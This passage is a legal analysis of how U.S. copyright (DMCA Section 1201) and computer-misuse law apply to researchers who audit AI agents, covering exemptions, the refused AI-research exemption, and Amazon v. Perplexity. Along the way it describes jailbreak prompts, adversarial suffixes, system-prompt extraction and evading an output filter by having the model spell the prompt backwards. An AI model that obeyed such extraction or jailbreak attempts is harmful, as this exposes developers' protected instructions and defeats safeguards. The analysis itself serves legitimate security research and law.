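Well before 2015, the Office had heard about researchers being deterred. In 2005, Alex Halderman and Edward Felten, computer scientists at Princeton, were studying copy protection on Sony BMG's music CDs. The CDs secretly installed software that left buyers' computers open to attack. Halderman and Felten delayed publishing while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA, and another researcher revealed the problem first. The Office responded in 2006 with an exemption that covered research on that sort of CD but not on other products, such as cars or voting machines.

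For the 2015 round, a group of academics including Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin proposed a general exemption for security research. Researchers told the Office that they had avoided or delayed projects because of the legal risk. The Register accepted that the ban was hindering legitimate research and that the permanent exceptions did not give researchers enough assurance.

The Librarian granted a cautious exemption. It covered only consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and implanted medical devices with their monitoring systems. The Office's 2017 form *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* lists the same categories. Researchers had to work in a "controlled environment", and the research could not violate "any applicable law". They also had to wait a year before starting research on anything except voting machines, so that agencies responsible for matters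 such as road and medical safety could prepare.

In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of devices and the word "controlled". The new text also allowed research on a computer, system or network with its owner's permission, which helps researchers study equipment they can't buy and take to a laboratory, such as a building's control system. The Office declined researchers' request to drop the condition about other laws. It had written in its 2017 study that it was unclear whether this condition impeded legitimate research.

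Critics objected that the condition made any doubt about the CFAA, the main computer misuse statute, a doubt about Section 1201 as well. A researcher might lawfully buy a device but be unsure whether one of the tests broke the CFAA. If it did, the researcher would lose the exemption and also face a claim under Section 1201. The threat of such a claim could deter research even if nobody ever proved a CFAA violation, since few researchers can afford to litigate the question.

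By 2021 the Copyright Office had changed its position. The Justice Department and NTIA also supported the change, according to Rapid7 (2021), which had proposed the new wording. The Librarian replaced the condition with a warning that researchers may still face liability under other laws. As GitHub explained in *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021), a researcher who breaks another law no longer automatically loses protection under Section 1201.

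In the same round, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source software, asked the Office to mention privacy research by name in the exemption. The Office declined because it thought the existing wording already covered a wide range of flaws, including some that expose personal data. Privacy researchers can cite that interpretation, but the exemption does not expressly mention their work.

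### The constitutional challenge in *Green v. Department of Justice*

In 2016 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, sued the government to remove the need for exemptions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helped them. They argued that the bans in Section 1201 violated the First Amendment by blocking research and other speech that depends on access to locked works. They also argued that the rulemaking was a prior restraint because it made people ask an official for permission before they could speak.

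The first appeal, in 2022, concerned their own projects. Green wanted to publish an academic book on security research that included example code. The government said the law did not forbid this, so the court found no credible threat that he would be prosecuted. Huang wanted to sell a device for saving and editing encrypted video. The court thought he would probably lose because the law restricted what his code did, not any idea it expressed.

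In 2024 the same federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the broader attack on the statute. It held that Section 1201 mostly regulates conduct, and that Green and Huang had not shown that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. It also did not accept that the rulemaking was a prior restraint, because the Librarian considers whether a use is lawful and whether the ban harms it, without judging anyone's message. A researcher could still argue that applying the law to a particular project is unconstitutional, but would normally have to wait for a credible threat of enforcement before bringing that challenge.

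### The 2026 renewal

The present exemption runs until October 2027. The Office received four petitions to renew it, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). They came from Blaze and Bellovin, the computer scientist Michael Specter, the Software Freedom Conservancy and MEMA, a trade association of vehicle suppliers.

The petitions suggest that the threats have continued. Blaze and Bellovin (2026), in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, swore that within the last three years copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over research on voting systems. They also knew of software companies that had threatened journalists for reporting on security research. Specter (2026), in a separate petition, cited interviews by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas as evidence that researchers still worry about the DMCA. None of this shows how often threats stop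 a project. Blaze and Bellovin name no companies, and a renewal petition needs only a minimal showing.

The Office found it sufficient. On 28 October 2026 it announced that the Register intended to recommend readopting every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The medical device case suggests what successful opposition looks like. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association supplied sworn declarations about how companies lock and license their servicing software.

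If the Librarian follows the recommendation, the security research exemption will continue unchanged until October 2030. The Copyright Office itself may change before then, because the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028 in June 2026. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), written for EFF, criticises the bill as far more than the technical reorganization its sponsors described.

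### Auditing scaffolding on one's own laptop

An auditor needs an exemption only if there is an access control to break. In *MDY*, the court held that World of Warcraft's anti-cheating software did not control access to the game's code, because players could already read that code on their own disks. Claude Code's files are tedious to read but require no key, and Anthropic supplies the setting that logging proxies use. Reading the files or logging the traffic therefore probably doesn't violate Section 1201.

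Suppose instead that a later version of an agent encrypts its prompt on disk and decrypts it only while running. An auditor extracts the key on their own laptop and reads the prompt. That is circumvention, so the wording of the exemption matters. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) published the current rule, which keeps the 2021 text.

The exemption applies to "computer programs", and the agent's client is obviously one. The system prompt could be a harder case because it also resembles ordinary prose. Copyright law defines a program as instructions that directly or indirectly bring about a result in a computer, and a system prompt arguably fits that definition. A developer that locked the prompt separately from the code might dispute this.

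The auditor must also work either on a "lawfully acquired device or machine" on which the program operates or on a computer whose owner has authorized the work. A laptop the auditor bought qualifies, even if the agent's terms of service prohibit reverse engineering, because those terms don't change how the auditor acquired the laptop. If an employer owns the machine, the auditor can get the employer's authorization. The auditor has not acquired the developer's servers and would need the developer's permission to work on them, so the exemption gives no right to break into a server for instructions that never reach the client.

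The purpose must be "solely" good-faith security research, which the rule defines as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". This is the hardest condition for many audits to meet. Under the exemption, a researcher could lawfully break the lock to study how an attacker could exploit a prompt, but probably not to study how the same prompt slants the agent's advice.

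| What the auditor wants to find out | Would the exemption cover breaking a lock to do it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a malicious web page can make the agent run a command without asking | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| Whether the agent leaks users' email addresses to websites | Probably, because this exposes personal data |
| Whether the agent secretly marks requests from certain users | Uncertain, because the developer may have intended it |
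| Whether the agent favours some companies' products | Probably not |
| Whether hidden instructions bias its answers on politics | Probably not |

Many real audits would fall between these rows. Claude Code's instruction to trust a helper agent's outputs can create a security risk if the helper has read a hostile web page, even though the instruction looks like a matter of style. An auditor investigating that risk has a security purpose. Someone who decrypts the whole prompt out of curiosity and later notices the instruction has a weaker claim, because the exemption depends on why they gained access. A dated test plan would be useful evidence of purpose.

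According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for good-faith AI research with a purpose other than security. The Copyright Office refused a proposed exemption for such research in 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

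The auditor must also work in an environment "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". A test account and a disposable project on a laptop should satisfy this, but running a deliberately weakened agent on a live website, or on files containing customers' data, might not.

The exemption also sets two conditions on what the auditor does with the findings. First, the auditor must use them "primarily" to promote the security or safety of the devices that run the program, or of the people who use those devices. Reporting a flaw to the developer and publishing it after a fix would fit well. Because the condition says "primarily", a researcher may also gain a publication or a fee, but selling the flaw to criminals would plainly fail. Second, the auditor may not use or keep the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. Posting the decrypted source on GitHub would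 put the exemption at risk and also invite a takedown notice.

An auditor who meets every condition has a defence only to a claim for the act of circumvention. Under the statute, the exemption is no defence to other copyright claims, so the auditor still needs fair use for any copying. The exemption also gives no protection from other laws, including the CFAA, according to the rule's final paragraph. The terms of service still apply.

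### Why the exemption does not cover sharing tools

An auditor who has written a program to extract the key may want to release it so that others can check the result, but the exemption doesn't cover releasing it. Congress let the Librarian make exceptions to the ban on circumventing, but not to the ban on tools, so the Copyright Office has no power to extend the exemption to tools, however strong the evidence. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) noted that distributing a tool seemed to be illegal even where the user's act of circumvention was lawful.

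The permanent exceptions allow more sharing of tools than the three-year exemption does. The encryption research exception lets a researcher give a tool to a collaborator or to someone who will verify the work, and the security testing exception lets people distribute some testing tools. But these permissions apply only to research that meets the narrower conditions of those exceptions, so an auditor who relies on the three-year exemption cannot use them.

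The law is unclear even for a tool that the auditor never shares, because the statute forbids people to "manufacture" circumvention tools as well as distribute them. The phrase "or otherwise traffic" suggests that Congress was concerned with dealing in tools, and an exemption for circumvention would be of little use to someone who could not write the necessary code. These are good arguments that the ban does not cover private tools, but a cautious auditor would still want a lawyer's opinion.

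Most of today's logging tools are probably safe, because they don't break an access control. For example, agent-interlude and claude-trace copy data that the client already handles unencrypted. Extracting a hidden decryption key would be riskier. Forging proof of being the official client would be too, if a court treated that check as an access control.

An auditor in that position can still publish a description of the flaw and how they found it. Green's case gives some support for this, because the government accepted that the law allowed an academic book with example code. It gives less support for posting a finished program that decrypts the prompt for anyone who runs it.

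## The refused copyright exemption for AI research, 2023 to 2026

The security research exemption probably doesn't cover an audit for political bias or for favouritism towards certain companies. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption that would cover this kind of research. The Office named the proposal Class 4 and refused it in October 2024, mainly because most of the research described to it did not seem to break Section 1201. The refusal therefore helps some auditors but doesn't change the legal position of others.

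### What the supporters asked for

Weiss's petition concerned bias in generative AI models and suggested no wording for a rule. Weiss filed no comment in the first round and did not speak at the hearing, so others developed the proposal. They included HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report software flaws; the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research; and a group of academics at MIT, Princeton and Stanford.

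These supporters asked for much more than Weiss had. They wanted to protect "trustworthiness" research on any AI system, which meant testing for discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output as well as bias. Their draft rule copied most of the security research exemption's conditions but required researchers to use their findings mainly to make the system more trustworthy.

The supporters said that account requirements, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can send in a given time) and guardrails (measures that stop a model from producing certain content) got in their way. Researchers sometimes get past these barriers by opening a new account after a ban or writing a jailbreak prompt (a message designed to make a model produce something its developer tried to prevent). The supporters feared that a company could call this circumvention. The Hacking Policy Council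 asked the Office to say so plainly if it thought these barriers were not access controls.

Parts of the government were sympathetic. The Justice Department section that prosecutes computer crime wrote that research into bias could be as important for AI as security research has been for computer networks. It asked the U.S. Copyright Office to clarify that the existing exemption covered security research on AI, and to consider how best to cover research into bias and other harmful output. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support of the research. NTIA, which the Register must consult, went furthest, recommending an exemption and supplying a draft in a September 2024 letter to the Office.

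### Who opposed it

None of the opponents that NTIA listed was an AI developer. The bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that a rule about "AI systems" might let people break the copy protection on films, because manufacturers were adding AI to disc players and televisions. ACT | The App Association, a software trade group, wanted policymakers to deal with AI before the Office widened any exemption. A coalition of film, music, news and video game associations called the proposal premature and far too broad.

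The opponents' most effective objection was that supporters had not identified a digital lock that researchers needed to bypass. Someone who opens an account while planning to ignore its terms has broken a contract, and the Copyright Office has no power to excuse that. Steven Englund, speaking for the entertainment and news associations, told the hearing that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, an exemption would make no difference.

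The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains her recommendation, calls the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright. She thought all four fair use factors would favour the researchers if their work would otherwise infringe copyright. But supporters of an exemption must also show that Section 1201 itself hinders the research, and she found that they had not.

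### Which techniques circumvent something

Perlmutter first narrowed the proposal to generative AI that companies host and customers use over the internet. The supporters' evidence was nearly all about services like ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. They gave no example of Section 1201 hindering research on a device or on a model running on the researcher's own computer. One paper they cited explained that researchers favoured Meta's downloadable models because they could test them without risking account suspension.

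She then asked of each barrier whether it was an access control, and whether the researchers' methods circumvented it.

She accepted that a login is a standard example of an access control, because the user has to supply a password or key. A researcher who hacked past one might well violate Section 1201. But the supporters described people signing up with valid details, borrowing a colleague's account, or opening a new account after a ban. Most trial courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person has no permission to use them. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), for example, a company entered a competitor's website with a password issued to somebody else. The court held that the company had not bypassed the login, because it had entered a real password as the system required.

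Rate limits did not seem to Perlmutter to be access controls. They require users not to send requests too quickly, whereas the statute describes a measure that requires users to apply information or a process. The supporters mentioned two workarounds. One was to wait a little longer after each error message, which is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. OpenAI's documentation shows programmers how to do this. The other was to rotate IP addresses so that requests seem to come from different computers. Perlmutter thought this probably wasn't circumvention either, but she called the evidence thin. She relied on one trial court decision about a website that blocked traffic from certain cloud providers but not others.

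Guardrails took more analysis because the term covers several things. Some are filters that check a message before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user. Others are hidden instructions, such as a system prompt, or extra training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. Perlmutter found that none of them makes the user supply anything like a key, because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts will pass. Guardrails can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them; in one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content under those conditions.

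Even if guardrails were access controls, she doubted that jailbreak prompts circumvent them. A role-play that disguises a question about malware goes through the same system as any other message, and the evidence did not show that it switched the safeguards off. She thought the closest example to ordinary circumvention was a string of seemingly random characters that researchers add to a prompt to defeat the model's training. She was unsure that even this affected the safeguard more than a cleverly worded question does.

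She also considered fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even by accident when the data is harmless, which suggested to her that the safety training was not an effective lock.

### Why the Register blamed the platforms

Researchers had clearly met obstacles, but Perlmutter attributed them to the companies' control of their own services. A company can suspend an account, withdraw information it once provided, or change a model while someone is testing it. An exemption from Section 1201 would not prevent any of this. A paper the academics themselves cited acknowledges that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

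She examined two examples in detail. In *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, the researchers cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspension. But they did not say that they would have evaded the suspensions if the law had allowed it. In the second example, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees, but nothing in the record showed that it had threatened a claim under Section 1201.

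NTIA read the evidence differently, giving weight to the academics' statements that legal uncertainty discouraged research. It also pointed out that breaking a contract may have much milder consequences for a researcher than violating Section 1201. Perlmutter answered that nobody had identified a project that Section 1201 had stopped. Deterrence is hard to prove this way, because people rarely publish accounts of studies they decided not to do. She did not require a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but she wanted concrete examples because she doubted that researchers' fear had a sound legal basis.

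Perlmutter also thought that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal. If the Office had exempted bias testing with jailbreak prompts, for example, a company could have argued that a journalist who used the same prompts for another purpose was breaking the law.

### The disagreement over system prompts

NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits. It argued that treating a second account opened after a ban as circumvention could turn ordinary disputes between websites and their users into criminal matters. But it disagreed with the Register about the kind of jailbreak most relevant to reading an agent's scaffolding.

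In its letter, NTIA gave the example of a developer that adds a safeguard to stop a model from revealing its system prompt. The prompt may be a copyrighted work, and in ordinary operation the safeguard keeps users from seeing it. In NTIA's view, a researcher who extracts the prompt with a jailbreak would therefore be circumventing an access control. NTIA meant this as a reason to grant the exemption, but a developer suing a researcher could cite the same passage.

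Perlmutter rejected this view in a couple of sentences, referring back to her general analysis of jailbreak prompts. That analysis does not fully answer NTIA's example. She had reasoned that guardrails let through an almost endless variety of prompts, but those prompts mostly produce text other than the system prompt, so they don't show that anyone who asks can see it.

Her reading still seems the better one, for a reason she did not spell out. An access control has an authorized way through, such as entering a password, but an instruction never to reveal the prompt does not. The instruction is a request that the model may or may not follow, and a user who gets the model to reveal the prompt anyway has not obviously circumvented an access control. A court could read circumvention more broadly, though, because the statutory definition includes the words "avoid" and "bypass".

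### A denial and a partial win

The Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation, and the final rule took effect on 28 October 2024 (Federal Register (2024)). IPWatchdog correctly reported the outcome as a denial. There is no exemption for trustworthiness research, and researchers who must circumvent an actual access control to do it have no more legal protection than before.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the Hacking Policy Council, called the same decision a partial win. The council had asked for a plain statement if the Office thought Section 1201 did not cover the barriers, and it largely received one. A researcher accused of violating Section 1201 by jailbreaking a chatbot can now cite the Register's view that jailbreaking is unlikely to be circumvention. Unlike an exemption, that view does not expire after three years or depend on the researcher's purpose.

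Register Perlmutter's interpretation is weaker than an exemption would have been. Courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. She also repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence in front of her. And because she considered only hosted services, she did not discuss unpacking a client, decrypting traffic on one's own laptop or altering an installed program. For those activities the decision is a denial, though an auditor can try to extend some of its reasoning to them.

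As a compromise, NTIA had suggested reading "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption broadly enough to cover some biased or harmful output. Perlmutter declined, writing that nobody had asked to expand that exemption and that the evidence might not have supported it. She added that it wouldn't help much because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the computer owner's permission, and the researchers had neither for a company's servers.

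That last reason doesn't apply to someone who decrypts an agent's files on their own laptop. Such an auditor could still argue NTIA's interpretation in court, with a little support from the Justice Department's letter. But the department acknowledged in that letter that the exemption might not cover research outside security, so relying on this argument would be risky.

### Two later rulings on access controls

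Trial courts have since considered similar questions in cases about collecting data from websites. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and IGN, accused OpenAI of violating Section 1201 by ignoring its robots.txt files, which list the pages automated visitors should leave alone but don't block access to them. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim, reasoning that robots.txt, like a "keep off the grass" sign, doesn't control access.

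An instruction telling a model not to reveal its prompt resembles robots.txt in that both are written requests that depend on the recipient's cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because a visitor can disregard robots.txt, while the instruction is addressed to the developer's own model, which often obeys and withholds the text. The ruling therefore supports Perlmutter's reading but does not settle the question.

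In *Reddit v. SerpApi*, Reddit alleged that SerpApi and other companies disguised automated searches to get past Google's defences and copy Reddit posts from the results. Most of its DMCA claims survived a motion to dismiss in 2026. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that anyone violated Section 1201. But it suggests that a system for telling people from machines can plausibly count as an access control, even on a website that anyone can visit. This seems to weaken Perlmutter's tentative view that rotating IP addresses is harmless, at least where a site uses more than a simple block list.

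Neither ruling binds other courts. The losing side usually can't appeal such a ruling until the whole case ends, so guidance from an appeals court could take years.

### Applying the test to an agent

An auditor can ask the Register's two questions about each layer of an agent: whether a measure requires people to supply information or go through a process to reach a copyrighted work, and whether the inspection method gets around that measure. Only the answer for logins rests on a substantial line of court decisions.

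| Layer | Does Section 1201 probably forbid getting past it? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed code | No | Inference, with support from an appeals court |
| Encrypted traffic on one's own machine | Probably not | Inference |
| Login | Yes if the auditor hacks it; usually not if they enter valid credentials | Fairly settled among trial courts |
| Check that the client is genuine | Possibly, if the auditor forges the proof | Inference, and the hardest case |
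| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | Probably not | Disputed between the Register and NTIA |

A compressed code file needs no key, so it resembles the game code that the court in *MDY v. Blizzard* refused to treat as locked. A developer could still argue that restoring readable names and line breaks means "descrambling" the program, a word that appears in the statute.

An auditor can log Claude Code's requests without decrypting anything by changing the address they are sent to. The legal position is a little less clear if the auditor adds a certificate instead, because the proxy then decrypts messages. But the encryption is meant to keep outsiders from reading a connection between two computers, and the auditor owns one of them. The client also holds the prompt in readable form before encrypting it, so the encryption does not control the auditor's access to that text.

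Some programs accept only the developer's own certificate. An auditor who patches out that restriction has disabled a protective measure, which is legally riskier than changing a setting, though the developer would still have to show that the measure controlled access to a copyrighted work. Decrypting the reasoning and summaries that OpenAI returns encrypted would be riskier still, since only OpenAI's server is meant to read them. A defendant could still argue that Section 1201 does not apply, because it protects only copyrighted works and text written by a model has no human author, but no settled rule covers that argument.

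Perlmutter's reasoning about valid credentials applies directly to an auditor who tests the agent through their own account, or through a replacement account opened after a ban. She added that placing this conduct outside Section 1201 did not mean she approved of it. Computer misuse law has its own test for access without permission.

The client check that readers found in Claude Code's leaked source looks the most like a password. A value that only the official program can easily send would fit the statute's description of applying information with the owner's authority. It is less clear which copyrighted work the check protects, because the auditor already has the client and the server returns newly generated text rather than a copy of the developer's software.

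*MDY* is the closest precedent, and part of it favours developers. The court held that World of Warcraft's anti-cheating software controlled access to the live game, including the sights and sounds players encounter while connected to Blizzard's servers, but not to the code on players' disks. It found that the maker of a program for evading that software had violated the ban on circumvention tools. Anthropic could compare its hosted service to the live game. An auditor would reply that Blizzard's artists and writers created the game world, whereas Anthropic's staff wrote little or nothing of what an agent says in its replies.

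How the auditor handles the check could also matter. If a patched client still sends the genuine value, the auditor can argue that this is like using a valid password, though the developer would say that the value was never valid for altered copies. Writing separate software that forges the value looks much more like a bypass. Sharing that software could also violate the ban on circumvention tools, which no exemption can lift.

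The Register's reading and the robots.txt ruling both favour an auditor who gets a model to reveal its prompt despite instructions not to. A developer could strengthen its position by adding a filter that blocks any reply containing the prompt's text. An auditor who evades that filter by asking the model to spell the prompt backwards comes closer to a bypass than one who just asks for the prompt. The Register did not consider output filters to be access controls, but she was discussing filters against harmful content, not filters that protect a particular document.

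### The 2026–2027 cycle

Perlmutter invited researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting their work. That round, now under way, drew 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, according to Gayed, compared with eleven in the round that included Weiss's. The Office grouped the 25 petitions into ten classes in its notice of 28 October 2026.

Gayed describes six of the ten classes, and none of the six concerns AI research. They cover captioning, disc playback, removing viewer-tracking software from smart TVs, video games (two classes) and repair. One of the other four may concern AI research, but if not, researchers can no longer add a class for it because the deadline for petitions passed on 24 August. In that case, this process could not produce an exemption for AI research until about 2030.

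Supporters of the ten proposals have until 7 December 2026 to file their evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Opponents must respond by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Gayed expects hearings in the spring.

The notice contains one statement about AI, in reply to publishers' concerns about an exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit universities break locks on copyrighted works to analyse them by computer. The Office said that the exemption permits these researchers, within its limits, to compile training data for AI models. However, the version for written works excludes computer programs. A university researcher may therefore be able to decrypt novels to train a model, but cannot use the same exemption to decrypt an agent's client and read the model's instructions.

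## Amazon v. Perplexity and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

An auditor who bypasses no digital lock can still face a claim for using someone else's computer without permission. In the United States, such claims are mostly brought under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 with hackers in mind. The risk to anyone who sends requests to a developer's servers depends on what counts as authorization and, since August 2026, on who counts as accessing the servers when software acts for a person.

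### What the CFAA forbids

The provision most relevant to auditors forbids obtaining information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. The term covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in practice includes nearly every computer on the internet.

A first offence is usually a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to five years, if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A separate provision covers damage to computers, which includes making them unavailable. That provision requires either an intent to cause damage or unauthorized access, so an auditor whose automated tests accidentally slow down a service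 they have permission to use probably doesn't violate it.

The victim can also sue. A private plaintiff has to prove the elements of the offence and at least $5,000 in losses within one year, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating and responding to the access, so a large company can reach $5,000 with a few days of engineers' time. It probably doesn't include embarrassment over a published prompt, since the Supreme Court has described the definition as focusing on technological harm. California's own computer crime statute, which companies often add to a CFAA claim, has no minimum loss.

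### How courts have read "authorization"

The CFAA does not define authorization, and companies have long argued that anyone who breaks their terms of service lacks it. Courts have mostly rejected that argument, except when the company has told the person to stay away.

The exception comes from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks at once. With its users' permission, it accessed their Facebook accounts and had promotional messages sent to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

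The court held that breaking Facebook's terms would not by itself have violated the Act, and that Power could at first have reasonably believed its users' permission was enough. But Facebook's letter withdrew any permission Power had, and Power's access after that was unauthorized. The law firm Jones Day, in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), reads the case as letting a platform shut out a third party even when users have willingly shared their logins.

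*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is more encouraging for researchers. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether employment websites discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. They argued that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution, but the federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., did not need to decide that, because he held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. The plan closely resembles an audit of an AI system for bias. But a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and no website operator had told these researchers personally to keep out.

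The next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court narrowed the other half of the offence, exceeding authorized access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for an improper reason. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies also do.

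That footnote still allows a weaker version of the argument about terms of service. In *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a commentator argues that *Van Buren* leaves contract law to govern access that depends on obeying contract terms. The majority's reasoning points the same way, since the justices worried about criminalizing people who check the news on a work computer or use a false name on a social network.

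*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned pages that anyone can read without logging in. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn sent it a letter like Facebook's. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded, in a preliminary ruling, that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to such pages, since nobody needs permission to see them. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court then found that hiQ's scraping and fake profiles breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

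### A shopping agent in Amazon's store

Perplexity is an AI startup best known for its search engine. Its web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, for example, the browser loads Amazon's page in the normal way, and the Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on what to click. The Assistant carries these out in the browser, which is logged in to the user's Amazon account, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

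Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, the short label that a browser sends to each website. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and the California statute.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. This applies the reasoning of *Power Ventures* to an AI agent. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

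### The ruling of 4 August 2026

A three-judge panel then overturned the injunction. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon had met the $5,000 requirement in the trial court, so the appeal depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The panel followed *Van Buren* in defining access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one using it to enter Amazon's system.

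The judges treated the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. They relied on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, including the browser maker Mozilla. The brief explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In the judges' view, Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

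Neither side's preferred precedent fitted the case well. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that *Power Ventures* dealt mainly with authorization and hardly at all with access. Perplexity's side cited *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. The panel thought the Assistant did more than collect such data.

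The judges resolved any remaining doubt by applying the rule of lenity, which requires courts to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They also worried that under Amazon's theory an ordinary shopper could be committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

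Calling the Assistant a tool supports this argument less than it may seem to, since a burglar who uses a crowbar still enters the house. The court decided the case on whose computer made the connection. ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's computers, so a court could well treat OpenAI as the one entering a shop's computers.

The panel confined its holding to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the evidence before it, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley adds that a company with more control over its agent, or with servers that contact the website directly, might still be liable. The panel was also only predicting, early in the case, who would win. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate its site through terms of service for its users.

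*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but notes that it is not the outright reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for.

Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the decision in place. The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that the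 Assistant communicates differently from how the judges understood it, the question of who did the accessing could reopen.

### Toolmakers gain more than users

The ruling helps people who write inspection software. EFF says that CFAA risk often comes up when it advises programmers, even those who merely build tools that let other people visit websites in new ways. The developer of a logging proxy such as agent-interlude is in an even better position than Perplexity, because the program runs entirely on the user's machine and takes no instructions from the developer's servers. If somebody uses the program during unauthorized access, the developer probably did not access anything.

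The person running the tool gains much less. *Policy Pulse* points out that using a tool does not give someone authorization they lack, so an auditor who sends an AI agent to probe a service is as responsible for the access as if they had typed each message. The panel did not decide whether Amazon's customers had permission to shop through the Assistant. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those customers. Amazon's conditions of use are addressed to its customers and cover anyone who causes an agent to be deployed.

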